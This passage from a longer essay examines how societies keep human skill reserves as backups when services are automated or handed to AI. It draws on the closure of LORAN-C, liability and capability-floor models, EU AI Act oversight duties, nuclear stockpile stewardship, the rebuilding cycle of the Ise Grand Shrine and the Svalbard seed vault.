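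The administration's budget volume *Terminations, Reductions, and Savings* estimated that closing LORAN-C would save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. It gave three reasons for closing the system: only a small group of long-time users still needed it, it could not back up GPS in its current state, and several agencies already had backups for their most critical uses. It added that closing the stations did not rule out building a national backup later. FPRI's opinion article *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) objected that this estimate left out the cost of shutting down, demolishing and cleaning up the sites.

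Congress allowed the closure of Loran-C on condition that the Coast Guard certified it (U.S. Coast Guard, *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal*, 2010). The Department of Homeland Security also certified that the country did not need the stations as a backup for GPS, according to Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup* (2010). The department that would save the money also decided whether the reserve was necessary. The shutdown began on 8 February 2010.

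Four years later a committee of the House of Representatives reopened the question, according to the government's history of the system, *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*. In 2017 a bill proposed building eLoran, an improved version of the old system, for about $200 million, according to *Congress Report Suggests $200M for eLoran System* (2017) by the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for such a backup.

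In 2018 Congress passed a law requiring a land-based backup for GPS's precise time signals. The deadline was 2020, and Congress supplied $10 million for a demonstration, according to RNT Foundation's *National Timing Security and Resilience Act sent to President* (2018). But the law made the requirement "subject to the availability of appropriations", as quoted in RNT Foundation's *DOT must establish a terrestrial backup for GPS* (2026). The government could therefore comply without building anything until Congress provided the money.

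In May 2025 officials were still listing the options in NTIA's *Inventory of Complementary, Alternative, and Augmentative PNT Solutions* (2025). In June 2026 an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) called the system that the 2018 law required "unimplemented".

Closing LORAN-C may still have saved money. At about $38 million a year, the savings over 16 years come to roughly $600 million, three times the proposed cost of eLoran, and the closure looks sensible if GPS never fails for long. The administration's assurance that the country could build a backup later looks much weaker, because 16 years have passed without one, even though both parties supported the 2018 law. A company that scraps its manual controls, expecting to buy new ones if it needs them, is making the same assumption.

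### Liability and legal floors

The simplest remedy is to make companies pay for all the damage they cause. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation's capability is 0.57 when it bears 30 percent of the harm and 2.46 when it bears all of it. Liability might also turn a reserve into a selling point. Gan and Gan cite a model by Andreas Bauer in which a firm can show customers that it is competent by keeping its fallback skills and accepting liability.

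Liability does not make organisations keep practising when AI is very good. The organisation whose people catch only 21.5 percent of errors already bears the full harm, and it has given up practice because practice costs more on average than it saves. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a $10 billion claim deters a company worth $1 billion little more than a $1 billion claim would.

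A legal floor on human capability directly addresses the times when the AI fails. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of requiring that people be able to catch at least 50 percent of errors whenever this happens. With the weakest and the intermediate AI, the floor adds no cost because the organisation already keeps enough skill. With the best AI, it adds 0.106 to a cost of 0.701 per period, or about 15 percent.

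In this illustration, even with the floor, the organisation pays 0.807 per period with the best AI, a third less than the 1.203 it would pay with the intermediate one, so the savings from the better AI more than cover the floor. This is a good argument for imposing a floor when an organisation introduces a better AI, before it has spent the savings on something else. A 90 percent floor like the grid company's would cost more because it requires more than three times as much capability.

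Companies that bear little of the harm have the most reason to resist a floor. With the best AI, the same 50 percent floor adds 0.190 per period for the organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm. That is nearly twice as much, because this organisation starts with less skill and gains less from the errors its people catch.

The floor also has to be based on the right measure. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the rules for reactor operators to people who check AI, but setting the amount of practice they need by the detection target rather than by a number of shifts.

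### What the EU's AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires competent overseers to be assigned but does not specify how they should stay competent. Gan and Gan, citing the 2024 text, add that it also does not specify how to verify the overseers' competence when the AI is unavailable.

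The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties too, so regulators have until at least December 2027 to explain what "necessary competence" in Article 26 means in practice. If they accept a certificate from a course that an engineer took ten years ago, the requirement will do little to maintain a reserve. If they ask for a recent test result, taken without AI, Article 26 could work much like a capability floor, although companies might argue that the law does not demand that much.

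### Endowments, shared funds and inspectors

An endowment is money that an organisation invests so it can live on the income. It would protect a cadre from yearly budget cuts, but it is expensive to set up. The grid company would need to set aside $400 million to pay $16 million a year from a return of 4 percent after inflation. An endowment can also give others an excuse to stop contributing. The budget volume that ended LORAN-C also cut the yearly $1 million for the Truman Scholarship Foundation, on the grounds that the foundation's endowment was large enough.

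An industry-wide fund is more affordable. If ten grid companies each paid $1.6 million a year, they could keep one cadre of 55 engineers and their trainees. No company would lose its investment when an engineer moved to another member of the fund, which removes much of the problem Becker described. A compulsory levy on each unit of electricity would also stop companies from leaving the fund while still expecting its help.

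The companies may need the fund's engineers on the same day. If all ten use the same supplier's AI and the supplier withdraws it, each needs 40 people for round-the-clock cover, but the fund has only 55 in total. It would make more sense for the companies to share the teachers, the simulator and the tests, but keep their own crews. The fund could lend specialists if only one company's AI failed.

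Whoever pays for a reserve has a reason to overlook its faults, because they would have to pay to fix them. The judgement that LORAN-C was unnecessary would have carried more weight if it had come from outside the department that was cutting it. An inspector for the grid company's cadre should have a separate budget, choose the test cases and publish the results. The levy could pay for this, as long as the companies cannot reduce the inspector's share after a bad result.

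Inspectors can still be ignored. In June 2017, nearly three years before the pandemic, the health department's auditors warned that the stockpile's readiness could be at risk. Inspection results should therefore have automatic consequences. For example, the law could bar a grid company from handing any more districts to its AI until its engineers have passed the latest test. The ban should also apply if no test has taken place. Otherwise, a company could avoid it by delaying the test.

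### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

Money spent on a reserve could go to other ways of preventing harm. In Gan and Gan's illustration, replacing the weakest AI with the best reduces the share of errors missed over the whole period from 15.0 to 8.8 percent, even though people perform much worse during interruptions. A company with a poor checking AI may therefore prevent more harm by replacing it than by training more engineers. For many services, a second supplier or a copy of the old rule-based software will also be cheaper than employing people.

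Supporters of a cadre also cannot simply borrow the figure of $15 saved for each dollar spent, because it applies to natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra also warn that it is an average. If a government has already paid for the most urgent projects, the next dollar will save less. The same is true within a cadre, where the first few engineers who can run the hospitals' supply by hand are each worth much more than the fiftieth.

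A more serious objection is that a reserve may encourage companies to depend on AI even more. Suppose a cadre halves the damage from an AI failure in each district. If the company then feels safe enough to hand twice as many districts over to AI, the total damage from a failure is the same as before, and the company is also paying for the cadre. If the cadre exists mainly on paper and prevents less of the damage, the total is higher, and the public is less safe than it was without the cadre.

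The mask shortage shows how a reserve can create false confidence, though it does not prove that the reserve caused others to prepare less. The national stockpile was meant to supplement state and hospital supplies, but states had not kept stockpiles of their own and hospitals held as little as possible. The HHS Office of Inspector General blames cost-saving for the hospitals' low stocks and also describes an "unrealistic view" of what the national stockpile could do. Many officials knew the stockpile existed, but without up-to-date reviews they had no good way to find out how little it held.

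Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for more spending in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call societal resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. If they are right, diminishing returns are a weaker objection, because the most urgent projects in a neglected field are still unfunded. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. A single company could still dismantle its manual controls in an afternoon, but there would be more time overall to train people.

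Their argument is about resilience in general, and a cadre is only one way to provide it. A cadre is easiest to justify for services that cannot stop and have no independent substitute, such as the supply to hospitals. For these services, the rule requiring a passed test before further automation also answers the objection about false confidence, because the company can hand over another district only after its engineers have shown they could take it back.

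## Reserves that have lasted for decades or centuries

A few reserves have outlasted the kind of neglect that ended LORAN-C and ran down the mask stockpile. American nuclear weapons laboratories keep experts who judge the condition of warheads the country no longer tests. Carpenters at the Ise Grand Shrine in Japan still build in a style more than 1,300 years old. Gene banks around the world keep seeds alive, with duplicates in a vault on Svalbard.

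### Judging warheads without testing them

The United States carried out its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992. According to the physicist Schwitters, that year it also closed Rocky Flats, the plant that made plutonium cores for its warheads, and in 1995 it launched the Stockpile Stewardship Program to maintain the remaining warheads without tests. NNSA, the agency that had to relearn how to make Fogbank, runs the programme.

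Many weapons scientists doubted that this could work. Some had warned in the 1980s that expert judgement might decline within three to five years without tests. George Miller, who held senior posts at the Livermore weapons laboratory, told Congress in March 1992 that the country was not ready for much tighter limits on testing, partly because expertise would erode. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, Miller (2025) reverses that view and concludes that the laboratories do not currently need tests. He is not a neutral judge, because he helped to create the programme and later directed Livermore, but he knew the risks when he changed his mind.

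The experts stay in practice mainly by assessing every type of warhead each year. The team responsible for a warhead presents its evidence to the director of its laboratory. Experts from another laboratory examine the same warhead independently, and an internal "red team" looks for mistakes. The directors of the three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, who has a separate panel of advisers, then each report to the president through the secretaries of energy and defence. They have to say whether the country needs a nuclear test, and they are personally accountable for the assessment.

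In September 2025 Mark Schneider, a critic who wants the United States to resume nuclear testing, called certification a "quasi-political exercise" and said the laboratories had acquired vested interests. Miller answers that the assessments are expert judgement and "not a proof", but that this was also true before 1992. He says the country never tested enough weapons to measure their reliability statistically.

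That is a fair answer, but it leaves the programme without a test that the experts could clearly fail. Miller considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories and recommends an extensive outside review of the evidence, including the classified part. The last such review was in 1999. A grid company can run a clearer test by switching off the AI in one district for a day and observing the results.

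### The last designers who had seen a test

The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the United States had no more than 80 experienced designers of thermonuclear weapons, many of them retired. An article from about 2000, reposted by the campaign group Los Alamos Study Group, counted about 50 people who knew both how to design a weapon and which last-minute adjustments had made tests work. Half of those at Los Alamos were in their mid-50s. According to Brannen's *Nuke Expert Pool Shrinking*, the head of NNSA said in 2012 that scientists with testing experience numbered in the mid- to low teens, and all were due to retire within about five years.

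If about 14 of the 50 were left after 12 years, the group lost about 10 percent of its members a year. This happens to match the loss rate assumed for the grid company's engineers, although the two counts may not use the same definition.

At that rate the laboratories had about 25 years in which people who had worked on tests could teach people who had not. They wasted some of that time, because for several years after 1992, according to the article from 2000, they made little effort to recruit new experts or record what the old ones knew. But some newcomers did learn from experienced test designers. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the astrophysicist Guzik did so after arriving there as a doctoral student in 1987, and he joined the staff in 1989, in time to work on some of the last tests.

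The laboratories also replaced some of the lost experience with better tools. According to Miller, their supercomputers improved by a factor of ten million over 30 years. Physicists have used the new simulations to explain old test results that had puzzled the people who ran the tests, including one in which energy seemed to go missing. They could do this because the laboratories kept their test records and kept paying people to work on them.

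### Making designers design

Assessing an old warhead does not teach anyone to design a new one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which argues for new warheads, says that extending the life of old ones exercises only a few of the critical skills at a time and that others have atrophied. It also thinks the laboratories rely too heavily on simulation. Miller rejects the case for new tests but agrees that the skills for making major modifications have atrophied. Since the two sides want such different things, their agreement is fairly strong evidence that some skills have atrophied.

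Congress had already tried to address the problem by creating the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in the defence act for 2016. The law, now in the U.S. Code as *Stockpile responsiveness program*, requires NNSA to "continually exercise" every ability it would need to design, certify, produce and deploy a nuclear weapon. One objective is to pass on "knowledge, skills, and direct experience" from each generation of designers to the next. Staff can do this by building prototypes, running flight tests and planning how they would certify a design without exploding it. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) adds that the projects let early-career staff lead teams.

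This is the independent design exercise described earlier, but required by law. The law makes it harder for a manager to cancel the exercise when budgets are tight. But it does not set a minimum number of designers or designs, or require a test of whether the younger generation has learned the job, so NNSA could comply with a very small programme.

The practice is now turning into real work. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* combines four existing activities into a Rapid and Advanced Capabilities programme, which will develop prototypes for production. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that the administration requested $499 million for the programme in 2027, compared with $305 million for its parts the year before. RAND's work on submarine designers suggests that real projects maintain skill better than substitutes.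 But a deadline gives managers a reason to assign the hardest tasks to people who can already do them.

### The long restart of plutonium pit production

NNSA kept its assessors but lost much of its manufacturing ability. After Rocky Flats closed, the country had no plant that could make pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, in quantity. Los Alamos made a small batch between 2007 and 2011, then stopped. In October 2024, 32 years after Rocky Flats closed, Los Alamos completed the first pit that NNSA accepted for a new warhead. According to Hoagland, this re-established a dormant manufacturing capability.

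One accepted pit is far short of the 80 a year that Congress requires. NNSA plans to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a plant it is still building at Savannah River in South Carolina, and promises to reach 80 a year "as close to 2030 as possible". Liang puts the 2027 request for this work at $4.9 billion, up from $3.4 billion.

Closing the plant may have been reasonable. The country was dismantling warheads and needed almost no new pits for most of those years, so it saved decades of upkeep. The decision looks worse when the loss of expertise is counted. NNSA writes in its plan that it is restarting processes that only its most experienced employees or retirees may have seen, and that many of those now retiring never took part in producing warheads. Experts can spend a whole career maintaining a product without learning how to make it. Similarly, a grid company whose engineers check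 the AI's schedules every week could find that none of them has ever built a control system.

### Staff and money in 2025 and 2026

The programme has recruited heavily. NNSA's workforce, including contractors, grew from about 42,700 people in 2018 to about 62,800 in September 2023. The share eligible to retire fell from 33.0 to 18.8 percent between 2016 and 2023. However, more than half of the staff had worked at their present site for less than five years, although some brought experience from elsewhere. Turnover among contractors reached 10.6 percent in 2022, then fell to 6.7 percent the next year, after a pay rise and when technology companies were offering fewer jobs.

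The agency does not know what it will cost to keep these people. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) examined a 20-year plan for the programme's science and engineering. NNSA had ranked 46 investments in buildings and equipment but had not fully assessed its need for staff. When it asked its sites for estimates, they wanted another $1.2 billion a year for the scientific workforce alone, more than NNSA had expected to spend on the whole plan. Officials considered the estimates unreliable because they were so high, and left them out. GAO found that the laboratories had also interpreted the request differently. It recommended that NNSA fully assess its staffing needs, and the agency has described steps it will take.

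Congress provided $20.38 billion for nuclear weapons work in 2026, plus most of a separate $3.89 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). For 2027 the agency requested $27.44 billion, and by July 2026 a House committee had proposed $22.07 billion. Only $3.31 billion of the 2026 money was for research, technology and engineering, the closest figure to the cost of the cadre and its tools. That is twice what the country spent on nuclear tests in 1985, which Miller puts at $1.65 billion in today's money. The 1985 figure excludes the research that the laboratories also had to pay for, so the comparison understates the cost of relying on tests.

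The 2027 request also eliminated a separate $100 million budget for academic programmes, which support university research and help train the staff the laboratories will need in 2040. The amount is less than half a percent of the request. The House committee described the cut as a realignment and told NNSA to keep a strong supply of talent. A Senate committee wanted to restore at least some of the money.

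Williams (2026), who heads NNSA, told Congress that the agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on weapons production. The trade publication Exchange Monitor reports that NNSA was also planning to hire about 100 federal employees to make up for earlier losses. More production should give designers and factory workers the practice they have lacked. But urgent orders could take the best people away from the yearly assessments, which have to continue even when nothing is wrong.

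### Rebuilding the Ise Grand Shrine

The Ise Grand Shrine has two main sanctuaries, the Inner and the Outer Shrine, each with an empty plot beside it. About every 20 years, carpenters build a new wooden sanctuary on each empty plot to the same plan as the old one. Priests then move the sacred objects across at night, and workers take the old buildings down. The Inner Shrine was first rebuilt in 690 and for the 62nd time in 2013. The next rebuilding is due in 2033, and preparations opened with ceremonies in 2025.

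The arrangement lets each generation learn from the one before. A carpenter might join as an apprentice in their twenties, do skilled work in their forties and supervise in their sixties. Preparations take about eight years, and smaller shrines on the site need work at other times, so the carpenters keep working throughout the 20-year cycle. The old building stands next door until the new one is finished, so carpenters who are unsure about a joint can check the original. Metalworkers, weavers and swordsmiths also make about 1,600 new treasures and garments for each rebuilding, some using techniques for which there is little other demand.

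Nobody knows for certain why the cycle is 20 years. The whole explanation may be that a thatched roof and unpainted posts set directly into the ground do not last much longer than that in a wet climate. Passing on the craft may have been a side effect that people came to value later.

The 2013 rebuilding cost about 55 billion yen, roughly $560 million at the time. Spread over 20 years, that is about $28 million a year, less than twice the cost of the grid company's cadre and trainees. The shrine paid about 33 billion yen from its own funds, and donors gave the rest. Each rebuilding also needs around 10,000 cypress trees. In the 1920s the shrine began a 200-year plan to grow its own, and in 2013 its forest supplied about a quarter of the timber.

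### How Ise recovered from a break of more than a century

For most of the Middle Ages, a national tax paid for the rebuilding. When civil war left the government unable to collect the tax, the work stopped. The Outer Shrine went without a full rebuilding from 1434 to 1563, and the Inner Shrine from 1462 to 1585. By the time work resumed, every carpenter who had taken part in the previous rebuilding had been dead for decades.

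Fundraising revived the practice. Nuns from Keikoin, a convent near the shrine, travelled the country asking for donations, and one of them, Seijun, raised enough to rebuild the Outer Shrine. Her successor, Shuyo, won support for rebuilding the Inner Shrine from Oda Nobunaga and Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlords who were reuniting Japan.

The builders could do the work because they had lost less knowledge than one would expect after such a long break. Priests had kept written descriptions, including a register from 804 that lists the buildings and their dimensions. During the break, workers had patched the sanctuaries and put up temporary ones when they could find the money. Carpenters elsewhere in Japan had kept building wooden shrines and temples, so the basic skills never disappeared.

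Even so, they did not restore everything. Architectural historians think that in 1585 the builders put the Inner Shrine's treasure houses beside the main hall instead of behind it, and that the mistake lasted until 1889. The recovery was therefore more like the revival of the F-1's gas generator than an unbroken tradition. People with related skills, good records and old examples could produce something close to the original. No essential service depended on the shrine in the meantime, but a grid company could not accept such a delay or an undetected change in the layout.

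The shrine survived another change of funding in the twentieth century. The Japanese state had been paying for the rebuilding, but after the Second World War the new constitution separated religion from government. The rebuilding due in 1949 was delayed until 1953 and funded by private donations.

### The seed vault on Svalbard

A gene bank stores seeds of many varieties of crops and their wild relatives, so that plant breeders can look for useful traits such as resistance to a new disease. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008, holds spare copies for gene banks around the world. It now keeps more than 1.3 million samples, usually of about 500 seeds each, at minus 18 degrees Celsius. Norway built the vault for about 45 million kroner (about $9 million at the time), and storage is free. Each gene bank still owns the seeds it deposits, and only it can take them out.

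Frozen seeds age slowly but eventually die, so the gene banks periodically germinate a few seeds from their own stocks. If too few sprout, staff grow some of the remaining seeds and store the new harvest. Nobody at Svalbard opens the boxes to do this, so the vault depends on the gene banks to notice when a batch is aging and send a fresh one. If all the gene banks that deposit there closed, the seeds in the vault would gradually die.

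Regrowing a collection takes skill. Insects can carry pollen between two varieties of faba bean in neighbouring plots, and the harvested seed is then no longer true to either variety. Staff need to know which crops to separate, how many plants to grow to preserve rare traits, and where each variety will flower. They also need records of where each sample came from and what earlier growers observed, because unidentified wheat is of little use to a breeder.

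### The withdrawals for ICARDA

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept one of the world's most important collections of wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas at Tel Hadya, near Aleppo in Syria. It had been sending duplicate seeds to Svalbard since 2008. When the civil war reached the area, ICARDA moved its headquarters and international staff away. Syrian colleagues kept the gene bank's freezers running for some time, but ICARDA could no longer grow the seeds there or distribute them normally.

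In 2015 ICARDA asked for about 38,000 of its samples back, the first withdrawal anyone had made from the Svalbard vault. Its scientists sowed them in Lebanon and Morocco, where they were building new gene banks. If staff sow a packet of 100 seeds and each plant yields 40 good ones, they harvest 4,000, enough to restock their own gene bank, supply breeders and replace the packet in the vault. In February 2017 ICARDA returned about 15,000 new samples. It withdrew more in 2017 and 2019, and kept sending back fresh seed.

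ICARDA's use of the vault is the best evidence here that a reserve can do the job people built it for. But ICARDA had advantages that the users of a recovery archive would lack. The vault only had to replace the seeds, because experts who already knew how to run a gene bank had survived and stayed in the organisation, two other countries offered fields, and donors kept paying.

In October 2016 water ran into the vault's entrance tunnel and froze, though it did not reach the seeds. The builders had expected the permafrost around the tunnel to refreeze after construction, but it had not. In 2018 Norway proposed spending 100 million kroner on improvements, more than twice the vault's original cost.

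### The Crop Trust's endowment

The Crop Trust, an international fund set up in 2004, uses an endowment to help pay for the vault and the gene banks behind it, so that a gene bank does not have to find a new donor every three years. The trust has estimated that the most important international collections need $34 million a year, which would take an endowment of $850 million at a 4 percent return. By the mid-2020s the endowment held about $300 million, which would yield $12 million a year at that rate.

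The trust uses the money to make longer commitments than an ordinary grant allows. In 2018 it agreed to give the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines $1.4 million a year indefinitely. Gene banks with such agreements have to meet targets, such as how many of their samples are healthy, available to breeders and duplicated elsewhere. The trust can therefore check the living collections it pays for, whereas it can't check the seeds in Svalbard's sealed boxes.

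Gene banks with an endowment that covers about a third of their funding needs still depend on yearly grants for the rest, but the endowment would keep one bad budget from closing them immediately.

### What the three have in common

| | Stockpile stewardship | Ise Grand Shrine | Svalbard and the gene banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is kept | Experts on warheads, their laboratories and old test records | Carpenters and other craftspeople, written plans, forests | Living seeds, records about them, and staff who can regrow them |
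| How people exercise it | Yearly assessments, refurbishment and prototypes | A new sanctuary about every 20 years, smaller jobs in between | Germination tests and new crops from old seed |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, through yearly budgets | The shrine and private donors | Norway, other governments and donors, and the Crop Trust's endowment |
| How people check it | Rival laboratories and red teams, but no explosive test | By comparing the new building with the old one | Seeds sprout or they don't |
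| Where it nearly failed | Faded design skills, and no plant able to make pits in quantity since 1992 | More than 120 years without a full rebuilding | War in Syria, and water in the tunnel |

All three keep their skills or seeds in regular use. Where regular use stopped, as it did with making plutonium pits, the ability was lost even though the organisation survived. Experienced people also work alongside their successors for long enough to teach them. At Ise, the rebuilding schedule provides this overlap. The weapons laboratories nearly failed to get this overlap because they hired too few people in the 1990s.

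The funding for these reserves is less secure than their long lives suggest. The weapons programme has to ask Congress for money every year, and has received it because presidents and generals have wanted the programme, not because anyone set money aside. Ise once had income from a national tax but lost it. Only the Crop Trust has an endowment meant to last for ever, and it is the youngest of them.

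These reserves also have customers in ordinary years, which may matter more than where their money comes from. The armed forces want refurbished warheads, worshippers want a new sanctuary, and breeders want seeds. If a cadre that only waits for an AI to fail were disbanded, nobody would miss it the next month. The grid company could give its cadre a customer by copying the warhead assessment. Every year, its chief engineer and an independent team would each tell the regulator whether the company could still run without AI, and the regulator could not approve further automation without both reports.

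### The reserves that did not last

These cases are subject to survivorship bias, because people write about the reserves that survived. Suppose 80 percent of organisations that start a reserve arrange for generations to overlap, and that this doesn't affect whether the reserve lasts. About 80 percent of the survivors will still have overlapping generations, and a researcher who visits only them may conclude that the overlap is why they lasted.

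The regular practice that admirers of Ise recommend is probably not enough to preserve a custom without a powerful patron. A Japanese chronicle records that in 812 the Sumiyoshi, Kashima and Katori shrines also had a 20-year rebuilding cycle, but none of them rebuilds on that cycle today. Ise, unlike them, is dedicated to the goddess from whom the imperial family claims descent, so someone powerful nearly always wanted to pay for the rebuilding.

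Gene banks have failed too. Looters destroyed collections in Afghanistan in the early 2000s and Iraq's national gene bank in 2003. A typhoon flooded the Philippines' national gene bank in 2006, and a fire damaged it in 2012. Iraq had earlier sent some of its most valuable seeds to ICARDA in Syria, which protected them until war broke out there. These cases support keeping copies in several countries.

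The failures in earlier sections partly correct for the bias. The mask stockpile, LORAN-C and Britain's submarine designers all lost either steady funding or regular work, so both seem to matter. But reserves may also lose their funding because people have stopped caring about them. If so, an endowment would keep paying the experts without making anyone check whether they were still good at their jobs.

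### Slow crafts and fast systems

A carpenter who worked at Ise in 1993 could do much the same job in 2013. A supplier that makes 20 changes a week to a grid's AI would make about 20,800 over the same 20 years. None of the long-lived reserves described here has had to keep up with nearly that much change.

Diseases in farmers' fields change while the seeds at Svalbard stay the same in storage, so breeders rarely give an old variety straight back to farmers. They cross it with modern varieties to add the trait they need. An old manual schedule for a power grid would similarly need updating before crews could use it on a network with new lines and more customers.

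The weapons programme has faced more change than the other two. Miller says its method is valid as long as modifications stay well grounded in the designs that the country tested before 1992, with enough margin for error. For most of 30 years NNSA mainly refurbished old warheads, and Miller compares the results to a restored Chevrolet from the 1980s. Its designers are only now beginning to move further from the originals.

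A grid company could adopt the same condition. It would record the range of power flows, temperatures and switching patterns that its engineers have checked for themselves, and keep the AI within that range until they have checked more. The AI would then improve the grid only as fast as people could follow, and the savings the company gave up as a result would be part of the cost of its reserve.
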